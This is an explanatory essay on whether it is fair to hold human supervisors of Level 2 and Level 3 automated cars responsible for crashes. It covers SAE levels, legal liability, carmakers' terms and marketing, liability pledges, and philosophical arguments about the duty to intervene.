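# Holding the human supervisor of an automated vehicle responsible: is it fair, and does supervision work?

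## What the person in the driver's seat is asked to do

Many new cars can steer, brake, accelerate and change lanes by themselves, but most of them still need a human supervisor, usually in the driver's seat, who watches the road and steps in when the automation is about to make a mistake. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had this kind of driver assistance by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Carmakers' terms generally make the supervisor responsible for what the car does, as does traffic law in most places.

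Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, works under this arrangement. TechSpot reported in *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) that on one trip through San Francisco, his Tesla Model Y drove past roadworks on Geary Boulevard and up Twin Peaks, then parked at a lookout, while he sat behind the wheel. He estimates that he relies on the software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), about 95% of the time. Uber's app scores drivers on things like braking and acceleration, and his score rose from 70% to 98% with the software driving. None of this changes his legal position. For instance, texting at the wheel is still illegal in California when the software is in control.

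Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving car division, so he was better qualified than almost anyone to supervise a self-driving car. He was taking his son to a Boy Scouts meeting, on a drive he had done hundreds of times, when he wrecked his Tesla Model X on a residential street with the self-driving software engaged and his children in the back seat. Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem* describes the crash, drawing on Krikorian's own essay.

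Whether people can do this job affects whether it is fair to hold them responsible for it, since it is hard to blame someone for failing at a task that nobody could perform. But the answers to these two questions can differ. A person might knowingly take on a difficult task and owe others an explanation when it goes wrong, and a person might be able to catch an error that somebody else should have prevented.

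### Who watches, and who takes over

The car industry describes automation on a scale from Level 0 (the person does everything) to Level 5 (the car drives anywhere, in any conditions, without help). The engineering association SAE International publishes the scale, and the current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The level depends on how the work is divided between the person and the machine. The two jobs that matter most here are watching the road and acting as the fallback, which means taking over when the automation cannot continue.

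| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Car | Person | Person, at any moment | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3, conditional automation | Car, within set limits | Car | Person, when the car signals | BAIC's Arcfox AlphaS, in a road pilot |
| 4, high automation | Car, within set limits | Car | Car, which can stop itself | Waymo's robotaxis |

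A higher level does not mean that the car can handle more situations. Tesla's Level 2 software drives through dense city traffic, while BMW's Level 3 system worked only on motorways and only up to 60 km/h. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the edition of the standard published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, makes explicit that the level applies to the feature in use at a given moment. The driver's job can therefore change several times in a single trip. The driver of that BMW could read email in a traffic jam but had to watch the road again once the traffic sped up.

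A driver using a Level 2 system must supervise it whenever it is on and be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the US carmakers' trade group (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*). Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's system still required this in late November 2026; the company added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. In Europe, Tesla now sells the software as Tesla Assisted Driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, traced the change to German complaints about the old name. Other makers advertise "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", which are sales labels for more capable Level 2 systems that require the same supervision.

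At Level 3, the person may look away from the road. In Germany that meant they could watch a film or read a book in slow motorway traffic, according to heise's *BMW removes Level 3 from 7 Series*. The law professors Gless and Ligeti (2023) explain in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* that a Level 3 driver does not need to supervise the technology, but that European rules require the driver to stay alert enough to respond to the car's signal, its warnings and mechanical failure. This allows reading but not sleeping, and in cases between the two, perhaps watching a gripping film with headphones on, it is hard to tell whether the driver has kept to the rule.

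Few private buyers can currently get Level 3. Mercedes and BMW both dropped it from their updated flagship cars in 2026. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes this to expensive sensors and the few situations in which the system worked. BMW had charged €6,000 for Level 3, compared with €1,450 for the hands-off Level 2 package in its iX3. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that in November BMW was still citing weak demand but continuing development. Mercedes now offers a system that drives from starting point to destination in cities, but DeMattia notes in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that it is Level 2 and that the driver must pay attention and keep hands on the wheel.

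China is moving the other way. The Arcfox fleet began its pilot on designated routes in January 2026 and had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October (Xinhua). BYD has permission to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026), and Changan expects mass production in 2027 (Gasgoo, *Zhao Fei*, 2026). But nearly everyone who supervises a car still does so at Level 2, where the car does much of the driving and the person may not look away at all.

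### Four people who are easy to confuse

Hashimi is a Level 2 driver, so he must watch the road continuously and correct the car without being told to. A Level 3 user must instead stay available and respond to a signal. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", as the law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *Level of Driving Automation*.

A safety operator is someone a company pays to supervise a test vehicle or robotaxi. Passengers in Tesla's Bay Area robotaxi ride with one: a person in the front seat who monitors the trip and is ready to take over, as Sherwood News' *robotaxis actually rule* describes. The watching is much the same as Hashimi's, but the circumstances are not. An employer can select operators, train them, limit their shifts and discipline them. Nobody does this for private owners. Tesla has promoted its software with a video of a 93-year-old San Diego woman who uses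 it to visit her family, and Osmonbekov quotes a trial lawyer, Brian White, who objects that the slower reactions or poor eyesight that make such a car attractive also make its owner "a poor backup for the software". (Hashimi earns money in his car, but Uber pays him to carry people. Supervising the software is his own affair, so he belongs with the private owners.)

The fourth person is the robotaxi rider. A Waymo rider has no driving controls to use and no duty to watch anything, so if the car hits a cyclist, the rider is a witness.

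"Supervisor" describes the person's task better than "passenger" or "driver" does. Some writers call both the Level 2 driver and the Level 3 user passengers. They reason that driving consists of steering and controlling speed, and that the car does both while the human is carried along. This fairly describes what the person's hands and feet are doing, but it also suggests that the person has little responsibility, because passengers ordinarily owe other road users very little. "Driver" suggests a degree of control that the person may not have in the second before a crash.

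### What "responsible" can mean

In an invented example, Ruth is supervising a Level 2 car at 70 km/h on a country road at dusk. The car has driven well for forty minutes. While she glances at the navigation screen for two seconds, the software mistakes a strip of fresh tar for a lane marking and steers toward the shoulder, where a cyclist is riding without lights. No alarm sounds. Ruth looks up and grabs the wheel slightly too late, and the car breaks the cyclist's leg. The manufacturer's engineers had already found the tar problem in data from other cars, but a manager had postponed the fix.

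Moral blame is the judgment that someone acted badly and deserves criticism for it. It does not require a court ruling, and it depends on what the person knew, what she could control and what excuse she has. Ruth did something most drivers do every day. Many people would blame the manager more, because he knew of a danger and left it in place.

A person is criminally guilty when a court finds that they committed an offense for which the state may punish them. The prosecutor has to prove the case to a high standard, usually against a particular person. Gless and Ligeti explain that European criminal law developed around individual guilt, that a car cannot stand trial, and that some countries, including Germany, do not hold corporations criminally liable. That leaves Ruth as the obvious defendant. The manager made his decision months earlier in an office, and tying it to this injury would take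 a long investigation. If two seconds of inattention is too small a lapse for the offense, then perhaps nobody is guilty of anything. Prosecutors do bring cases against drivers. TechSpot has reported a manslaughter charge against a Tesla driver whose car crashed into a Texas home with Full Self-Driving on.

In a civil claim for negligence, the cyclist seeks compensation and must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. Normally the cyclist only has to show that this is more likely than not, so Ruth could lose the claim even if no prosecutor would charge her, unless a statute shields her. The cyclist could also bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, based on a defect in the car or inadequate warnings. In the European Union, and for some claims elsewhere, the injured person does not have to prove that anyone at the company was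 careless.

Comparative fault is the rule for dividing the bill. Say the cyclist's losses come to $1,000,000, and a jury puts 25% of the fault on Ruth, 65% on the manufacturer and 10% on the cyclist for riding without lights. In the simplest version of the rule Ruth owes $250,000, the manufacturer owes $650,000 and the cyclist bears the remaining $100,000. (Details vary. In some places the cyclist could collect the whole $900,000 from the manufacturer and leave it to recover Ruth's share from her.)

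So for the same two seconds, a manager might deserve most of the blame, the driver might be the only person at risk of prosecution, and a company might pay most of the damages. The driver could be responsible in one of these senses but not in the others. Small changes to the story could also change who is responsible. If Ruth had been watching the road the whole time, there would be almost no case against her, and the product claim would stand. If she had ignored an alarm that sounded eight seconds before the swerve, much of the fault would move back to her.

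### The seconds before a crash

Researchers have names for the parts of that interval. This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate them. A Level 3 car is traveling on a motorway at 90 km/h (25 meters per second) while the person in the driver's seat reads. Roadworks, which the system cannot handle, close the car's lane 250 meters ahead.

- At 0 seconds the car sounds a chime and shows a message. This is the takeover request. SAE calls it a "request to intervene", and European rules call it a "transition demand".
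- At 4 seconds, having looked up, found the wheel and worked out what is wrong, the person steers or brakes on purpose for the first time. The takeover time is 4 seconds.
- At 10 seconds the car reaches the closed lane, which is the limit of what the automation can do. The time budget, measured from the takeover request to this point, is 10 seconds.

The person now has 6 seconds and 150 meters to check the mirror, slow down and change lanes. Taking over within the time budget is necessary for a safe outcome but does not guarantee one, because the maneuver must also fit into that budget and the first movement of the wheel may be clumsy. SAE's early summary of the levels, *Automated driving*, defines the request as a notification that the human should "promptly" begin or resume driving, but does not specify a number of seconds.

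In a silent failure, the car never asks the person to take over. The sensors do not register the barrier, no chime sounds, and the car carries on at 25 meters per second. Strictly, there is no time budget, because there was no request. The person has only the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment at which braking would help, which can be very short even for someone who is looking straight ahead. Suppose the car normally begins to brake 4 seconds before an obstacle. Until then, the supervisor cannot tell by watching the car whether it will brake. At the 4-second mark, the barrier is 100 meters away. Hard braking from this speed on a dry road takes about 45 meters, so the supervisor has 55 meters, or 2.2 seconds, to notice that the car has not braked, decide that it is not about to, and get a foot onto the pedal. Braking earlier every time would be safer, but the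 person would then be more or less driving the car.

If a Level 3 system fails without warning, it has not performed its task, since it was supposed to monitor the road while the person was allowed to read. At Level 2, the person has a duty to take control with or without a warning. Whether the person had a real chance to do so is a factual question that US regulators are now investigating. In 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of Teslas that ran red lights or drove against traffic with Full Self-Driving engaged, starting from six reports of red-light collisions, four of which involved injuries. Osmonbekov reported that the agency is examining, among other things, "whether there was prior warning or adequate time for the driver to respond".

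## Why manufacturers make the driver responsible

### The terms and the advertising

Tesla warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the Model Y owner's manual, that the car "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward". It says the software may also fail to detect cyclists, disobey traffic signals or drive too fast for fog or ice, and after each item it repeats that the driver must pay attention and take control if necessary. Tesla adds that these examples cover only a fraction of what can go wrong, that drivers are responsible for learning the limitations, and that they must keep watching even when the car gives no warning. Ruth, in the invented example, got no alarm before her car steered toward the cyclist, but that would not help her under terms like these, which tell the driver, "You are always responsible for safe vehicle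 operation."

Ford and GM ask for the same thing in calmer language. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) says that drivers using BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system, must give it their full attention and be ready to resume control at any time. It adds that BlueCruise "is not a self-driving or crash avoidance system". *Super Cruise*, from GM's connected-services brand OnStar, says that users of GM's equivalent system must keep their eyes on the road, and GM's *Hands-Free, Eyes On* gives the reason: "the driver is responsible for the vehicle". Ford says it designed BlueCruise to alert the driver before the system reaches its limits, for instance when the lane markings are too worn to read. Such alerts help with limits the car can detect, but not with silent failures, which it doesn't detect.

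The advertising instead emphasizes what the car does for the driver. On its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, Tesla promises that the car will "drive itself almost anywhere under your active supervision", under headings such as "Drives for You", and the button that turns the software on reads "Start Self-Driving". Further down, Tesla tells owners that they are responsible for the car's speed and control at all times, and warns them not to become complacent. Ford advertises "true hands-free driving" as less stressful and more enjoyable. Its advertising copy on a dealer's site, Whittaker Ford's *BlueCruise is Hands-Free*, presents the daily commute as an opportunity to "refuel, physically and mentally". GM's *Super Cruise 101* points out that some cars show how many minutes of a trip "can be enjoyed hands-free".

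Read literally, most of this is consistent with the terms, because a person can take their hands off the wheel and still watch the road. But it is hard to see how someone could refuel mentally while giving the road their full attention.

Tesla's promotion to older drivers has the same problem. In March 2026 the company reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying Full Self-Driving (FSD) in a Cybertruck, with the line "FSD Supervised can give you back your freedom", Osmonbekov reported. The video of the 93-year-old in San Diego followed in July, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the software "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Angel Reyes, a personal injury lawyer, objected that nobody should market a system that needs a capable driver to people who cannot drive safely without it. Musk could still be right about older people who would drive anyway, since they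 may well be safer with the software than without it. But someone who had given up driving and starts again because of the video adds a new risk.

Musk has also contradicted the manual directly. In December 2025 a user of X asked him whether drivers could text while using the latest version of FSD, and he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." A month earlier he had told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text and drive, "because that's really what people want to do". Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, contrasted these remarks with the law, which bans texting at the wheel nearly everywhere in the United States, and with the Model Y manual, which tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features. A driver who followed Musk's advice and hit someone would have broken both the law and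 Tesla's terms.

### California's ruling and the changes of name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Tesla to an administrative court over its marketing and won. From May 2021, Tesla had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" by saying the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do that then and still cannot, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge found both names misleading and wrote that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

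The penalty was light. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla dropped the word from its California marketing and kept both licenses, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" in March 2024.

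Tesla chose the name Tesla Assisted Driving to help secure approval in Europe, while its US website still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The European version is more restricted, but the driver has the same duty in both places, so Tesla evidently could use the plainer name in the US and prefers not to.

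Tesla may also have changed its old paperwork. Oliver Abcarius bought FSD for his Model 3 in August 2019. When he looked up the purchase agreement in 2026 to prepare a refund claim, he found that Tesla had added "supervised" language to his documents and that the link to the original contract no longer worked. Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago* reports his case and says the outlet confirmed the problem with several other owners. Gizmodo's *Tesla Owners Say Their Old FSD Contracts Were Quietly Changed* repeats the account and credits Electrek, so it is not independent confirmation. Owners who cannot open the original contract will struggle to show exactly what changed.

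The wording matters because Tesla promised early buyers something different. It sold them, for up to $15,000, a package that it said would make their cars fully autonomous through software updates, so supervision was supposed to be temporary. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 lack the hardware to drive without supervision. Unless Tesla upgrades those cars, owners who bought the package will have to supervise them for as long as they own them.

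### What the companies gain

Carmakers seldom explain why they leave the driver responsible, and some of the likely reasons are ones no company would publicize. The evidence from their conduct and accounts is stronger for some motives than for others.

The easiest reason to document is money. Tesla typically charges $99 a month for FSD, and Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of 10 million active subscriptions. At the current price, that many subscriptions would bring in almost $12 billion a year. Musk said in April 2026 that unsupervised driving in private cars would not arrive before the last quarter of the year, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping*. He had made similar promises for years. Selling a supervised product lets Tesla earn money from the software in the meantime. Ford charges $49.99 a month for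 BlueCruise and plans to introduce "eyes-off" motorway driving in 2028. GM gave a commercial reason for the driver education program it launched in 2023: "To increase usage, we must help drivers understand" the technology and their own responsibility.

Supervised cars also generate data for building better ones. Ford's engineers noticed that BlueCruise users kept taking the wheel to get more room beside large trucks, so they programmed the car to shift away from trucks by itself. The company has released five generations of the software since 2021 and credits "exhaustive real-world data". Ford says that it does not test unfinished features on customers and that some competitors do. Tesla's manual describes FSD as "an early access feature", and owners had driven 10 billion miles with it by May 2026. The companies' use of the data is documented, and it is reasonable to infer that the data was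 a reason for putting a responsible human in the seat, since regulators would be unlikely to let unfinished software collect those miles with nobody in charge.

Lighter regulation is a plausible motive too. Mercedes needed certification from California and Nevada before it could offer its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in those states, whereas Tesla, Ford and GM sell Level 2 systems nationwide without certification. Dutch regulators approved Tesla's software in April 2026 while stressing that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving". Tesla then gave up a famous brand name to help win approval elsewhere in Europe, so it clearly cares about having its software approved as a supervised system. It is harder to tell whether Tesla chose supervision because the rules are lighter, since software that needs a supervisor belongs under those rules anyway.

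Many critics suspect that manufacturers make the driver responsible mainly to save on liability. The saving would be real, since the law already treats a Level 2 driver as responsible, but no company has given this as its reason. Mercedes' move from Level 3 back to a Level 2 system is the best place to look for this motive, because it handed responsibility back to the driver. Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, explained the move differently at a press roundtable, conceding that Level 3 had been of limited practical use and that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' needs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). His explanation is plausible on its own, since Drive Pilot worked only on congested motorways, in daylight and good weather, and cost German buyers €5,000 to €9,000. Making the driver responsible also does not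 always protect the manufacturer, since a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash.

The companies may also sincerely believe that a human backup makes the car safer. Ford's monitoring of drivers fits this explanation. A camera follows the driver's gaze even through sunglasses, and BlueCruise switches off if the driver ignores repeated warnings to look at the road. A company that only wanted someone to blame could leave out some of these measures, though a record of warnings is also useful in court.

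Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with supervised FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. The Next Web notes that Tesla counts crashes differently from the federal data it compares itself with. Even a perfect comparison would show only that a human and the software together do better than a human alone, not how much the human contributes. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had one crash per 57,000 miles up to February 2026, but this figure doesn't show how much the human contributes either, because it covers every crash Tesla reported to the regulator, major or minor, and the robotaxis carried safety drivers until January.

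Musk's remarks on texting suggest that he regards the supervisor as a temporary precaution. He called the car "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and said Tesla would check its safety statistics before relaxing the rule. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pointed out to Rogelberg that this plan is flawed because statistics gathered while people were watching the road no longer apply once they stop.

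### Could liability stop the technology?

The strongest argument for sparing manufacturers is that holding them mainly responsible for crashes could stop the development of autonomous cars. The legal scholars Marchant and Lindor warned that this burden "may be prohibitive of further development". The philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) quote the warning in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* and take it seriously.

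Liability for crashes could discourage a manufacturer from selling a safer car. In an invented example, human drivers in a city cause 1,000 crashes a year at $50,000 each, and the drivers and their insurers pay the $50 million. New software would cut the number to 600. The city as a whole would be $20 million better off, but if the manufacturer had to pay for every remaining crash, it would face a new annual bill of $30 million. It could raise the price of the car to cover this, and buyers ought to accept the increase because their insurance should become cheaper. But buyers would pay the higher price immediately, while insurers may take years to lower their premiums, and the company cannot predict what juries will award. It might sensibly decide not to sell the software, and the 400 crashes a year that the software would have prevented would continue.

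Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin observe that even a 5% reduction in accidents would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States. They conclude that if autonomous cars reduce deaths, the state has a powerful moral reason to design liability rules that promote the technology.

The philosopher Patrick Lin has raised a difficulty with counting lives this way. If the cars halved a yearly toll of 32,000 deaths, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that the decision should be judged by the risk each person faces when it is made. Nobody knows in advance who the 4,000 will be, and everyone's chances improve, as they do with seatbelts, which occasionally trap someone in a burning car. They accept that this answer would fail if the cars raised the risk for some identifiable group. Cyclists might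 be such a group if the software were worse than human drivers at noticing them.

On this view, making the driver responsible has the further advantage of letting the technology develop gradually. A company can sell a system that handles motorways, learn from it, add city streets, and reach full autonomy in stages. Ford's adjustment for trucks is a small example. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also noted a drawback in 2014, which is that people who are disabled, physically impaired or elderly cannot use the car as long as the person in it has a duty to intervene. Twelve years later, Tesla was advertising a supervised car to some of these people.

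Marchant and Lindor themselves offer a reply to the makers' case when they write that full legal protection "diminishes, if not eliminates" the incentive to make small improvements in safety. Suppose the fix for the tar problem, which the manager in Ruth's story postponed, costs $2 million and would prevent crashes costing $5 million. If the company pays for those crashes, the fix saves it $3 million. If the drivers pay, the fix costs the company $2 million and gains it some goodwill at best. The manager has the data from every car and can repair all of them at once, while Ruth can only watch her own, so it seems better to put the financial pressure on him.

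The argument about innovation supports limiting what manufacturers pay, which a legislature could do with a cap or a shared insurance fund, but it gives no reason to say that the driver was at fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think partial liability could probably protect both development and safety, but they leave the design to others.

Automated driving has also continued to develop where there is no driver to share liability. In late May 2026, Waymo had 577 vehicles authorized for driverless operation in Texas, while Tesla had 42. But Waymo belongs to Alphabet, one of the richest companies in the world, and a smaller firm might not survive several large verdicts. The fear of liability is therefore a more convincing argument about small companies than about Tesla, Ford or GM.

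### Makers that promised to pay

Several manufacturers have offered to accept responsibility. Their promises are narrower than the headlines suggested.

| Maker and system | What it promised | Main limits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo, autonomous mode (2015) | "Full liability" | Mainly official trials | Unclear |
| Mercedes-Benz, Drive Pilot, Level 3 (2022) | Liability for crashes caused by malfunctions | Driver must take over when asked and keeps a duty of care | Gone from the new S-Class and updated EQS |
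| BYD, automated parking (2025) | Repairs, damage to others' property, injuries | China only; malfunctions and software errors | BYD still refers to it as a commitment |
| BYD, city driving, Level 2 (2026) | The same losses, with no cap | China only; one year; rule-abiding use | Still running |

The first promise came from Volvo, whose chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said in a speech in Washington that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. He made the pledge while asking for national rules to replace the patchwork of state laws, as Volvo Cars' *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving* records. The pledge had major exemptions and applied primarily to official trials, according to CarAdvice's *‘Very significant’*, so it gave ordinary owners little to rely on. Harris argued in *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About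 Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents* that the pledge hardly mattered, because every maker of autonomous cars would be liable for its mistakes anyway.

Harris's point applies to Mercedes as well. In 2022 Quick, in *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system*, relayed a report that Mercedes would be liable for any accident with the system engaged, whether or not the driver was paying attention. He added that the company hoped this would help it win approval from American regulators. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* describes a narrower commitment, covering only crashes caused by a malfunction of the company's technology. Mercedes-Benz is more cautious still in a legal guide last updated in May 2024, which says that liability depends on the individual case. According to the guide, a driver who causes an accident by failing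 to take due care is liable together with the vehicle's registered keeper, and Mercedes may be liable for product defects, as with conventional cars. On that reading, Mercedes promised roughly what the law already required of it. In practice, drivers benefited from Level 3 itself, because reading a book in a traffic jam was no longer a breach of duty. Drivers of cars already sold with Drive Pilot keep that benefit, but buyers of the new S-Class do not get it.

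The Chinese carmaker BYD has made the most generous offer. In July 2025 it promised to cover repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries resulting from faults in its automated parking, as Insurance-Canada.ca's *China’s BYD takes on liability for its new Level-4 autonomous parking system* (2025) reported. Owners can take a claim to BYD's after-sales staff instead of their insurer, according to The Standard's *BYD makes safety pledge for cars with proprietary assisted driving in China*. Parking is a cheap feature to cover first, since cars park slowly and seldom hurt anyone.

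In May 2026 BYD extended the promise to supervised driving in cities, where crashes can be much more serious. China Daily's *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents* (2026) reported that the cover is free, has no upper limit and does not affect the owner's later insurance premiums. A rival, XPeng, charges a subscription for its scheme and caps compensation at 1 million yuan, according to EVMagz. Wang Chuanfu, BYD's chairman, described the offer as taking on "Level 3 and Level 4 liability early during the Level 2 stage". The offer was also good marketing. By BYD's own figures, the share of owners who used automated parking rose from 21% to 93% after the first guarantee, while accidents stayed close to zero.

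BYD's offer is evidence against the idea that a company cannot afford to pay for a Level 2 system's crashes, though one year in one country is a limited trial. Even if BYD pays, the driver still has to supervise and could still be prosecuted for injuring a pedestrian.

BYD pays only if the driver was following the rules for using the system, and newmobility.news' *BYD pays out if its ADAS systems fail* (2026) warns that the meaning of "compliant" will matter when claims arise. If a driver who glanced at the navigation screen for two seconds, as Ruth did, still counts as compliant, BYD has taken over much of the financial risk of human inattention. But BYD could refuse to pay in many of the cases where a driver most needs the help if compliance requires unbroken attention.

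## When a duty to intervene is fair

Even if a manufacturer pays for a crash, as BYD has promised to, the police, the courts and the victim's family may still blame the driver. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think such blame is fair only if the driver had a real chance to prevent the crash. They accept a duty to intervene in the early years of automated driving, but think it becomes indefensible once the cars are good enough.

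### A real chance to prevent the crash

Their argument has five steps.

1. If automated cars crash noticeably less often with a person watching than without one, the person ought to watch, because lives depend on it.
2. The duty covers only dangers that a driver could reasonably anticipate and react to in time.
3. When the state holds a driver responsible for breaching the duty, it declares publicly that her inattention allowed an injury or a death.
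4. If she had no real chance to prevent the crash, that declaration is false, and the state wrongs her by making it.
5. So if people typically cannot intervene effectively, the state may not blame them for failing to.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin illustrate the first step with made-up figures. Suppose automation cuts accidents by 15%, and watchful drivers cut the remainder by another 15%. Of every 100 accidents that human drivers would have had, 85 would remain with automation alone and 72.25 with supervision as well. Supervision would prevent 12.75 accidents, so it is hard to see how a driver could justify reading a book instead. The duty makes the car less useful, since nobody can nap on the way to work or send the car off to find a parking space. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin set these losses aside as having no immediate ethical relevance.

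The third and fourth steps draw on the criminal law theorists Simester and von Hirsch. When the state convicts someone, it punishes her and also tells her and the public that she did something wrong and is to blame for it. Simester and von Hirsch argue that the state therefore has to get this right, and that convicting someone who did nothing wrong is "moral defamation". Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply the idea to carelessness as well as to serious crimes. They think it is wrong for anyone to publicly accuse a person of causing a death by inattention if she could not have prevented it, and worse when the accusation carries the state's authority.

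The state could truthfully say that Ruth, in the invented example, glanced at the navigation screen for two seconds. But convicting her of injuring the cyclist through carelessness would also imply that a careful person in her seat would have prevented the injury, and that may be untrue.

The argument applies most strongly to criminal convictions, because a civil finding of negligence condemns the driver less. An insurer can pay the cyclist without anyone judging Ruth's conduct. So the argument limits blame but doesn't settle who should pay.

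The state can discourage inattention without wrongly blaming anyone for a crash. It can fine people for texting at the wheel, for instance, whether or not they crash. Supporters of strict rules might argue that the threat of blame keeps drivers alert, even if courts sometimes blame the wrong person, but such fines can also discourage inattention.

The fifth step depends on what people can do. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had little data in 2014 and offered what they called an educated guess. They expected dangerous situations to be hard to recognize in advance, partly because software does not look tired, angry or distracted before it makes a mistake. They also expected failures to be extremely rare. German cars had about one accident with injuries per 1.46 million km between 2005 and 2009. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would take about 97 years to cover that distance. If an automated car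 had one such accident every 2 million km, its supervisor would wait an average of 133 years for one. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that an otherwise idle person could stay focused when accidents are that rare, but they say settling the question will require data.

These figures describe a car that drives at least as safely as a person when nobody is supervising it. A Level 2 car may need correcting every week, which gives the driver a reason to stay alert and some practice. The worry about attention therefore grows as the software improves, which is why Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept the duty only as an interim solution. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, similarly conclude that making the driver responsible for everything may be adequate at first but cannot last. The difficult period is when the software works well enough that drivers relax but still makes mistakes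 they need to correct.

### When supervision prevents more crashes than it causes

Supervisors can also cause crashes, by overriding a car that was about to respond correctly. This seems to have happened in Mountain View, California, in 2018. A Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get around a box truck. Waymo (2018) wrote in its crash report to the state that the test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and steered into the lane on his right. He had not seen a motorcycle that had just entered that lane at about 28 mph to overtake him. The two collided, injuring the motorcyclist.

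The driver was a trained professional who was paying attention and reacted quickly. In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive wrote that the software had been tracking both vehicles and would have avoided the collision by slowing down and shifting slightly within its lane. Waymo reached this conclusion by simulating its own product, so it deserves some caution. But the mechanism is plausible, because the software monitors every direction at once and the driver was looking at the car that worried him.

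Supervision therefore reduces crashes only if the crashes it averts outnumber those that needless overrides cause. Let *c* be the number of crashes the cars would have without supervisors, and *p* the share of these that supervisors prevent. Let *n* be the number of needless overrides, and *q* the chance that any one of them causes a crash. Supervision helps when

*p* × *c* > *n* × *q*.

The invented figures below start from 10,000 crashes by human drivers. In both columns, supervisors prevent 20% of the crashes the software would have had. They also make 85,000 needless overrides, and 0.5% of those end in a crash.

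| | Early software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without supervisors | 8,500 | 1,700 |
| Crashes that supervisors prevent | 1,700 | 340 |
| Crashes from needless overrides | 425 | 425 |
| Crashes with supervisors | 7,225 | 1,785 |

In Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's example, supervisors produce the second 15% cut in crashes with the early software. With the better software, the same supervisors, behaving the same way, do slightly more harm than good. Their overall effect shifts from benefit to harm at the point where the software alone would have 2,125 crashes.

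In reality, the supervisors' behavior would change. They might catch a smaller share of failures as failures became rarer, which would weaken the case for the duty. They might also override the car less as they came to trust it, which would strengthen the case. The formula alone is therefore not enough to decide when to drop the duty. It also counts all crashes equally, although preventing one head-on collision is worth accepting many dented bumpers.

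Waymo has measured one side of the condition. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) examined 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators in the driver's seat. Whenever an operator had taken over, the company could simulate what the car's software would have done from that moment. If the simulated car crossed another road user's path, a model of human reactions predicted whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

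The simulations produced 29 contacts that the operators had apparently prevented, or one every 210,000 miles. Five of these would have been serious enough to set off an airbag, out of eight such events in the whole dataset. This is good evidence that attentive supervisors can prevent crashes, although Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative rather than definitive.

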